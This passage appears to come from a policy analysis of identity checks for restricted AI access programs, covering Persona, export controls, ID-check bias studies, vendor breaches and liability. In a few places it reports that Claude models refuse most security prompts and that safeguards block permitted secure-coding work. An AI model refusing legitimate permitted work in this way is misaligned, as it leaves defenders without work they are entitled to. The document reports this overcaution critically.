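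A tester who works alone could register a company, but a one-person firm would fail Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers unless the firm itself held a recognised credential. The firm would also need an Enterprise plan or a developer account, because the cheaper Team plan only goes up to Defense Access. That is a minor obstacle compared with finding a second certified tester.

Some people are excluded because of the platform they use. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security apps complained that Claude Opus 4.8 refused most prompts. According to Anthropic's form, the developer had to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process yet and planned to offer one to Enterprise teams first. Since October, Anthropic has accepted applications through outside platforms that support its program. Most customers who use Claude through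 Amazon Bedrock still can't join, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated safety flags.

Specialist security companies do get access. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that ArmorCode joined the older, single-level program in August.

### Who got the strongest models first

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing's original 50 in June were based in 15 countries and included companies and nonprofits that produce widely used code. Anthropic didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how many were small or how evenly they were spread across those countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the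 European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Foreign authorities were therefore not entirely excluded, though ENISA's access doesn't necessarily help national agencies.

Smaller American banks were among those left out of Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity program. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) describes large banks passing on their findings to community and regional banks without access. Anthropic had at first required partners to keep their findings inside the program, but it relaxed this rule shortly before the June expansion. Shared findings help a small bank with software that it and the large banks both use, but they don't help it search for flaws in its own systems.

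Open-source maintainers outside the organisations Anthropic had chosen waited longer for access than the first partners. In June, Anthropic said it would give maintainers of critical software priority in later expansions. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, and in October it began offering free, regular scans of open-source projects. The scans give maintainers some of the benefit of direct access without having to apply for it. But maintainers still have to fix the flaws, and Anthropic acknowledges that the open-source community is severely short of resources.

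Individual maintainers have been able to apply for a Mythos model since 6 October, six months after the first partners got one. Moonshot released its comparable open model about a month after that date, so the wait used up most of the head start that restricted access was supposed to give defenders.

Anthropic is also moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier, without requiring a new approval for current models, while newcomers must go through the full review.

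In biology, the main barrier at first was where an organisation was based. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind's preview to US enterprises, then admitted only some foreign companies before September. For almost five months, a foreign vaccine laboratory could fail to qualify for ordinary access despite excellent controls against misuse. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories still covers only US universities.

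### People without the right document

Anthropic requires a physical ID and refuses temporary paper ones, so a person waiting for a replacement licence may have no acceptable ID, even though her government has already confirmed who she is. Anthropic also refuses digital IDs, which will exclude more people if governments stop issuing physical cards.

These rules make some sense as protection against forgery, because paper is easy to copy and a picture of a phone screen is weak evidence of identity. But a person with no accepted document can't pass the check by taking another photo.

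People in mainland China are excluded by location, whatever documents they have. Wu, a technology reporter in Shanghai, wrote in TechNode that the identity checks exclude Chinese users without passports, but that is probably too broad, since Anthropic also accepts identity cards and driving licences.

### Nationality, residence and location

A person's nationality is her country of citizenship, her residence is where she normally lives, and her location is where she is when she uses the model. All three can differ: a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand might use Claude while on holiday in Japan.

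| Rule | What it is meant to test | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's list of supported countries | User's location | Network connection, though a VPN can disguise it |
| Anthropic's ownership ban | Where a company's owners have their headquarters | Company registries |
| GPT-Rosalind's first preview | Where the organisation is based | Business registration |
| US order of June 2026 | Nationality and US residence | Passport or residence permit |

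A passport is good evidence of nationality but poor evidence of location. A company that uses passports to enforce a location rule will wrongly refuse emigrants from unsupported countries who now live in supported ones. It will also wrongly admit citizens of supported countries who live in unsupported ones.

The June order shows what can happen when a company can't check whether a rule applies to a user. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident.

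Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). GovCon Wire noted that even parts of the US National Security Agency had reportedly lost access to Mythos 5. An exemption two weeks later covered trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. By then, a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

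If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality and residence, it could have kept serving Americans. Its present checks would not be enough, because an American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. Better records would reduce the number of people caught by such an order, but would also make it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality. Anthropic's customers might have to check their own users' nationality too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed such controls.

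### The Russian passport complaints

In late October, Meduza reported complaints from Claude users who said Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. He used his paid subscription for work and personal projects. He said Anthropic banned him immediately after he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for the subscription.

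Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans. One of them published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter didn't identify the violations. Another user said he had appealed without success.

Anthropic has confirmed that it asks some users to verify their identity and that it may ban an account afterwards. Its published reasons for bans include repeated policy violations, breaches of its terms, being under 18 and creating the account in an unsupported location. Neither these reasons nor its policy on supported countries includes nationality. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence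 that nationality alone had caused the bans, and noted that nobody had authenticated the letter.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- Anthropic may have an unpublished rule against Russian citizens, or against those without permanent residence elsewhere. Meduza wrote that the bans reached people outside Russia who had no residency permit in another country. US export law draws a similar line, since it links a foreign person to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. But the June order had ended months earlier, and nobody has shown that Anthropic applies such a test to ordinary accounts.
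- Anthropic may treat the passport as evidence about location. Someone who opened an account in Russia and then emigrated would also have broken the published rule on where users may create accounts.
- The accounts may have looked suspicious already, which could be why Anthropic asked for identification. The letter fits this explanation best.

If the users' accounts are accurate, the timing suggests that the document played some part, but it could have been the last of several signals rather than a sufficient reason. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, so citizenship of an unsupported country doesn't always lead to a ban.

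The complaints don't show how common the problem is, because Russians who pass verification have little reason to post about it. It would help to know how many Russian passport holders in supported countries completed verification, what share of them Anthropic then banned, and how that compares with the share for users of other nationalities whose accounts had raised similar concerns.

### How often the software rejects genuine people

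The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides services to other federal agencies, ran a study of commercial identity checks between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 3,991 people who completed it. Participants used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five products, in random order. The researchers gave the products animal names to hide the vendors' identities.

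They then tested whether each product's rejection rate differed by age, sex, race or skin tone. They drew random samples from the participants to estimate how far a group's rate could differ from the average by chance, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that range.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range for equal treatment | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
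| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Dingo rejected more than one in five Black participants. Hedgehog shows why equal treatment is not enough, since it rejected about half of everyone.

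The ranges are wide, so a product can pass this test and still reject some groups much more often than others. Badger could reject 7% of one group and 22% of another and count as equitable. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 participants, and Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all rejected that group at rates near the top of their ranges. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with Dingo than of equitable performance by the others.

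An AI company's final rejection rate could be lower than these figures. Participants never learned whether they had failed, so they couldn't fix a blurry photo and try again, as Anthropic's applicants can. The products may also have improved since 2024. But the results leave out people who gave up partway through, some of whom probably found the software hard to use. The study also used American documents, while AI companies have applicants from many countries. Nobody outside the study can tell whether Persona's product was one of the five.

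If 200,000 legitimate people applied and the check had Marmot's error rate, about 21,000 would fail on their first attempt. Retries would help many of them, but the study doesn't report how many failed for a reason that would recur. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* describes plans to examine which step caused the most rejections and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. If people with such phones do pass more often, a program could exclude researchers in poorer countries without any rule against them.

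The newer Department of Homeland Security trials, which tested each step separately, found even larger differences between products. Three of the 16 face-matching systems failed for more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update, while Paravision said its system failed for fewer than 0.08%. A couple of vendors' software was better at extracting the face from the document for some demographic groups than for others, but most had consistently few such failures. A separate trial found that four of seven document checkers rejected too many genuine IDs to meet the department's minimum standard.

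A smaller test was more reassuring. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found that the department's system recognised every genuine selfie from 148 volunteers as live and worked consistently across groups. But with no failures among 148 people, the true failure rate could still be about 2%, and in a group of 30 it could be about 10%. A test this small could easily miss a difference between groups.

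### What the companies offer people they refuse

Anthropic's main reply is that refused applicants keep access to the general models and any lower tier they qualify for. That may be enough for a security team that does mostly defensive work, but not for a penetration tester.

Refused applicants can also reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends this particularly when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Reapplying should help people who made a mistake on the form, such as applying from the wrong account or choosing individual instead of business verification, since they can't correct a submitted application. It doesn't help people whom a rule excludes unless their circumstances change.

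Approved users can also be refused when they reapply. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum said a fault had removed access that OpenAI had already approved. Support staff reportedly confirmed the fault and told the user to verify again, but the system then rejected the user as ineligible. This is one person's account, but it suggests that companies should be able to restore an earlier approval without repeating the check.

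More precise safeguards would help both people who qualify for access and people who don't, because anyone whose work the general model stops blocking no longer needs to apply. Anthropic says it is reducing the number of secure-coding requests it blocks by mistake. It also warns approved members that its safeguards may still block permitted work, so passing the identity check doesn't guarantee that a defender can do her job.

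Neither company appears to publish how many people apply, what share it refuses, how many appeal or how many appeals succeed. Neither appears to publish breakdowns by country, document type or reason either, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants fail the vendor's check and how many pass it but are still refused.

Even a count of successful appeals would help show how many legitimate users are refused. If a company refused 1,000 people, 200 appealed and 80 won, it would have wrongly refused at least 80, and probably more, because some legitimate users don't appeal. Publishing yearly totals would give attackers very little help, unlike explaining why a particular check failed.

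## What changes when an outside vendor runs the check

An outside vendor can recognise many more kinds of document than an AI company could easily learn to check itself. But using one makes refusals harder to explain, exposes rival AI companies that use the same vendor to the same faults, and leaves applicants' identity papers with another firm that could lose them. It also gives part of a security decision to a business that may lose nothing when the decision is wrong.

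### Why companies delegate

To check IDs from most countries itself, Anthropic would need current samples of very many ID designs and staff to keep up with new forgeries. A vendor can spread that cost over many clients. It also learns from attacks on all of them, including the 27 million rejected selfies in Persona's fraud report.

OpenAI first hired Persona for a simpler job, screening new users against sanctions lists, which requires no document. Persona says it now screens millions of OpenAI users a month in 225 countries and territories, taking 18 milliseconds each time. OpenAI expected to want other identity checks later and chose a vendor that could supply them.

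Using an outside vendor keeps identity documents off the AI company's own systems. Anthropic says its vendor, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic doesn't copy the images, so a breach of Anthropic's systems should not expose them. Persona may protect the images better because identity documents are its business, but it also holds documents for many other clients, which makes it a more attractive target.

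### Passing the vendor's check and still being refused

Several people on OpenAI's forum say they completed Persona's check for the cyber program and then saw a single error message that covers two different problems. Either Persona couldn't verify the user's identity, perhaps because of a blurry passport, or OpenAI considered the account ineligible, perhaps because it had the wrong subscription.

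Persona's last screen doesn't establish whether a user passed the identity check. One user in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* reports that it showed only a message that he had completed the form, which someone who uploaded a forged passport could presumably do too.

That user logged the traffic between his browser and OpenAI. Before the check, OpenAI's system listed him as eligible, with no verification result. Afterwards it still listed him as eligible, but with a failed verification, which suggests that his subscription wasn't the problem. He had photographed his ID on his phone, so the log from his computer didn't include Persona's decision. Persona may have rejected him, or OpenAI may have recorded a pass as a failure. He asked OpenAI to compare its record with Persona's, and says support staff kept replying that they couldn't override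 the result.

Other reports suggest other causes:

- OpenAI can refuse someone before Persona sees a document. A user in *Trusted Access cyber verification error* describes failing at this earlier stage. The user had a free account, and individual access now requires a paid one, but someone else in the thread reported the same problem on a paid plan.
- A check can fail without the applicant seeing it fail. In *Passed Persona verification*, a user quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying that a check that appeared complete might have "failed silently".
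- OpenAI's rules can exclude someone with perfect documents. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may block access. Another user in the first thread already had cyber access through a work account, then opened a personal one at the suggestion of support staff. If the rule applied to him, a genuine passport would not have helped.

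Nobody outside the two companies can check these individual reports, and they can't show how common the problem is. Some users may have made the problem worse themselves, such as one in *Cyber authentication failure* who claims to have completed verification at least ten times and tried two accounts.

Two AI companies that use the same vendor can reach different decisions about the same person. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says Anthropic's program approved him instantly, while OpenAI's repeatedly refused him. Rick Song, chief executive of the vendor, Persona, told the security researcher vmfunc in *the watchers, pt. 2* that clients choose which checks to run and how to use the results. Persona therefore may not know why OpenAI refused someone, and OpenAI won't give the reason.

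OpenAI could catch errors in the transfer of Persona's result by comparing that result with its own record. The comparison would reveal nothing useful to a forger.

OpenAI has admitted to one error of its own. Around 19 August, users in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported losing Daybreak Blue access that OpenAI had already approved. OpenAI later said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This wording leaves open the possibility that the fault had let some people in without a proper check, in which case some of the later refusals may have been correct. But users who had passed properly also had to verify again, and one user in the same discussion reported that the system locked him out after three failed attempts.

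### One vendor for two rivals

A fault at Persona can affect applicants to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Persona's *Degraded performance* (2026) records a full outage on 4 February that disrupted verifications for an hour and 40 minutes. IsDown's *Outage in Persona* (2026) reports that in June a fault at Google's cloud storage service slowed Persona's ID and selfie checks in the United States for 2.6 hours. Switching to another vendor would not have helped if that vendor also stored its images with Google.

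Short outages do little harm when an application takes days anyway. A fault that removes one warning signal could be more serious, because the rest of the check may continue without it. Pingoru's *Persona Identities Outage History* reports that Persona's detection of risky internet addresses failed on 14 October, for about two and a half hours in Europe and 55 minutes in the United States. The effect on applicants would depend on how each client had set up its check. A cautious client would hold applications until the signal was restored.

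A shared vendor also lets attackers practise. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) lists the scooter company Lime and the game platform Roblox among Persona's clients. A forger could test a fake licence on a client where failure has no consequences for him, then use an improved version on an AI company. Persona might recognise the forgery the second time if its contracts let it compare applicants across clients.

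Concentration isn't entirely bad for security, though. Suppose a forgery has a 10% chance of beating any given vendor.

| | Chance of getting into at least one AI company | Chance of getting into both |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent vendors | 19% | 1% |
| One vendor, identical settings | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who needs only one capable model gets two independent chances if two companies use different vendors. A shared vendor makes it less likely that he gets in anywhere, but any weakness he finds works at both companies.

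### Who holds the documents, and for how long

Anthropic sets the rules for the data, so it is legally the data controller, and Persona must delete the documents within Anthropic's time limits. Anthropic's guidance for applicants doesn't say what those limits are. Persona may use the documents only to run and support the check and to improve its fraud prevention.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
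| Who holds the ID and selfie | Persona | Persona |
| Whether the AI company can see them | Yes, through Persona's platform | Apparently, through Persona's software interface |
| How long Persona keeps them | Not stated in the guidance | Up to one year, according to Song |

Song told vmfunc that no client can have Persona keep data for more than three years. If that's right, a critic on OpenAI's forum was wrong to conclude, in *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, that Persona kept IDs indefinitely. The critic inferred this because the three-year limit in Persona's privacy policy mentioned only face scans. The critic also pointed to Persona's public documentation, which shows how a client's software can retrieve an applicant's ID. The AI company can therefore still get documents held by the vendor, and a thief with the right login at the AI company might be able to get them too.

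### The exposed Persona code

On 16 February 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers reported finding 2,456 files of Persona's source code on the open internet. The files came from source maps, which turn the compressed code that a browser downloads back into readable code.

Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, confirmed the exposure in *Post-incident review*. An engineer had put the files on a test site on 4 February, and Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post. Alarming claims spread quickly because the site's address suggested government work and some of the code dealt with sanctions and financial crime.

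| Claim | What is established | Persona's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Persona exposed its code | True | Every user's browser already downloads the same code in compressed form |
| Customers' data leaked | No evidence of it | The test site held no customer data |
| Persona ran a watchlist service for OpenAI | Public records show a service named "openai-watchlistdb" from November 2023 | It compares names, birth dates and countries with sanctions lists, and stores nothing |
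| Persona compares ChatGPT users' faces with politicians' | The code contains such a feature | OpenAI doesn't use it |
| Persona reports ChatGPT users to financial-crime agencies | The code contains a filing feature | Financial institutions use it with their own credentials, and no OpenAI data goes through it |
| The site was linked to an immigration-enforcement tool called ONYX | Both used the name, but the researchers found no reference to the tool in the code | An engineer named the site after a Pokémon |

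The researchers also counted 269 possible checks in the code, and some news reports implied that every user went through them all. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no client uses all 269 (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). That is plausible, because a scooter company and a bank need different checks. But as vmfunc pointed out when publishing the full correspondence, most of Persona's replies are supported only by its own word. Song left about half of the researchers' 18 questions unanswered, and he didn't say whether police could get the data of people who fail a check.

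For AI companies, the exposure probably mattered more for fraud than for privacy. Persona makes its code hard to read so that attackers can't easily work out which signals it collects. Harris argued that anyone skilled enough to exploit the code could have done so without the source maps. That may be true of the best attackers, but Persona presumably disguises the code to slow down the others. He also acknowledged that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test sites and no alarm to detect them. Persona has since banned them everywhere and is introducing automatic blocking.

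### Breaches that did expose identity documents

Discord, a messaging platform, had a more serious loss the previous autumn. Its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) said an intruder seeking a ransom had got into customer-service records through a vendor. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. Discord said the vendor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

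Discord blamed its vendor, 5CA, for a breach. But 5CA said it had not been hacked and had never handled government IDs for Discord, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*. A user whose passport leaked would have had trouble knowing which company to hold responsible.

The breach also shows a risk in appeals, which critics of identity checks usually want more of. An appeal can put a second copy of a document in a help-desk system, where the original's deletion rules may not apply. Anthropic avoids this by reviewing appeals inside Persona's platform, as long as applicants don't also email their passports.

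Even a firm that specialises in identity documents can have them stolen. IDScan checks IDs for American businesses such as car rental firms, banks and cannabis shops. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reported that a dark-web market had been selling access to the scans. IDScan posted a notice about the breach on its website, but told search engines not to list the page. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reported that the company later estimated that 13 to 15 million people were affected. If that estimate and the 153 million figure are both right, the market had 10 to 12 scans for each person. IDScan didn't explain how it made its estimate.

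The intruders had access for 22 weeks, from 1 April to 2 September, and IDScan learned of it partly from the FBI. A longer break-in exposes more documents because new ones keep arriving. If a vendor checks 1,000 new people a week for an AI company, an intruder who stays for 22 weeks could get the documents of 22,000 people checked during that time.

| Vendor deletes documents after | Held when the intruder arrives | Added during the break-in | Total exposed |
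|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,000 | 22,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 year | 52,000 | 22,000 | 74,000 |
| 3 years | 156,000 | 22,000 | 178,000 |

Cutting retention from three years to one week reduces the loss by about 87%. After that, nearly all the remaining loss comes from how long the intruder goes unnoticed, so stricter deletion rules would achieve little more.

Stolen documents also help attackers beat later checks. A scan of a genuine licence gives a forger accurate details to copy and a portrait to imitate.

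### Why a list of security researchers is worth stealing

An applicant to a cyber program may interest a spy more than most people whose licences are stolen, because she may have access to models with loosened safeguards and perhaps to details of her employer's unpatched security flaws. An attacker who obtained a record linking her face and passport to the program would know to target her and could use the record to help impersonate her.

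An attacker with the list of users with access might start by sending them a fake email. In August, OpenAI sent emails titled "Action required: Reverify your Daybreak Blue access", which the attacker could copy closely. Hardware passkeys would protect the login, but a worried researcher might still upload her passport to a fake site or install malware.

Spies have targeted both security researchers and vetting records before. In January 2021, Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers to befriend real ones and infect their computers. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The government had collected those records to decide whom it could trust, so the hackers could use them to identify the people it trusted.

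An AI company could make the vendor's list less valuable by not telling the vendor which program an applicant is applying to. Persona can check whether a passport is genuine without knowing that its holder writes exploits. Withholding this would be harder with OpenAI's enterprise applicants, since Persona contacts them directly for the business check.

### What the vendor is paid to do

Clients want a vendor that doesn't drive away their customers. In its account of how it won OpenAI's business, Persona highlights its speed, wide coverage and a change to the matching rules that cut the share of users flagged by more than 40%. OpenAI's product lead said minimising false alarms was "really critical".

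That was probably a sensible change, since Song says more than 99% of matches on such lists are false. But if 10 of every 1,000 flags were real, cutting 400 of them could also remove several real ones without anyone noticing.

This problem is worse for access to restricted models. A bank eventually learns about many of the customers it should have rejected because it loses money on them, and it can complain to its vendor. If a vendor admits the wrong person to a cyber program, the main victim may be a hospital that has no dealings with the vendor or the AI company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how it pays Persona, or whether Persona owes anything after a mistake.

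An outside vendor can have a financial reason to skip part of a check. USIS, a private company, carried out background investigations for the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on people who needed security clearances, and OPM paid it for completed cases. The contract required USIS to review each case before submitting it. The Justice Department alleged in a 2014 complaint that USIS skipped the full review in at least 665,000 cases between 2008 and 2012, about 40% of the total, to meet its revenue targets, and told OPM that the cases were complete. OPM couldn't easily tell from a finished file that USIS had skipped the full review, and it paid the company performance bonuses during the same period.

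A former USIS manager exposed the skipped reviews in a whistleblower lawsuit. In 2015, USIS and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them, without admitting liability. USIS had investigated Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013, but it isn't established that a skipped review affected his case.

The comparison between USIS and Persona has limits. Software runs most of Persona's checks, so there may be no human review to skip. Clients also set their own thresholds, so if a check for AI access became too lenient, the AI company itself might have loosened it. Persona also risks losing two prominent clients if it becomes known for admitting impostors. But USIS's heavy dependence on OPM's business didn't prevent the alleged conduct, and USIS lost its OPM contracts only in 2014, years after the skipped reviews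 began.

### Who is responsible for a bad admission

Banking has a rule for relying on another firm's customer checks. Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lets countries allow the practice but leaves ultimate responsibility with the bank. The bank must get the customer's identity information immediately, make sure it can get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that the other firm is properly supervised.

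FATF Recommendation 17 covers a bank's reliance on another regulated business, such as a second bank that already knows the customer. FATF instead treats a hired vendor like Persona as the bank's agent, working under the bank's control, but the bank is responsible in both cases.

No rule appears to make providers of restricted AI models responsible for identity checks run by outside vendors. The proposed US rule on identifying foreign cloud customers would have come closest, since it made providers responsible for checks by their foreign resellers, but it covered rented computing power. The November chip rule is less relevant because it mainly concerns who owns a data centre's customers.

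European data-protection law makes a data controller, here the AI company, responsible for how its vendor handles personal data, so an applicant in Europe whose passport leaks can generally bring a claim against the company. No comparable rule protects a hospital attacked by someone the same check wrongly approved.

Anthropic already meets some of FATF's conditions voluntarily, since it sets the rules for the data and can open an applicant's record. A legal duty would add most if it came with inspections. Bank supervisors can examine customer files and fine a bank for weak checks before anyone proves that a criminal got past them. Without a supervisor like that, the hospital would first have to trace the exploit to a particular account, which it will rarely have the evidence to do.
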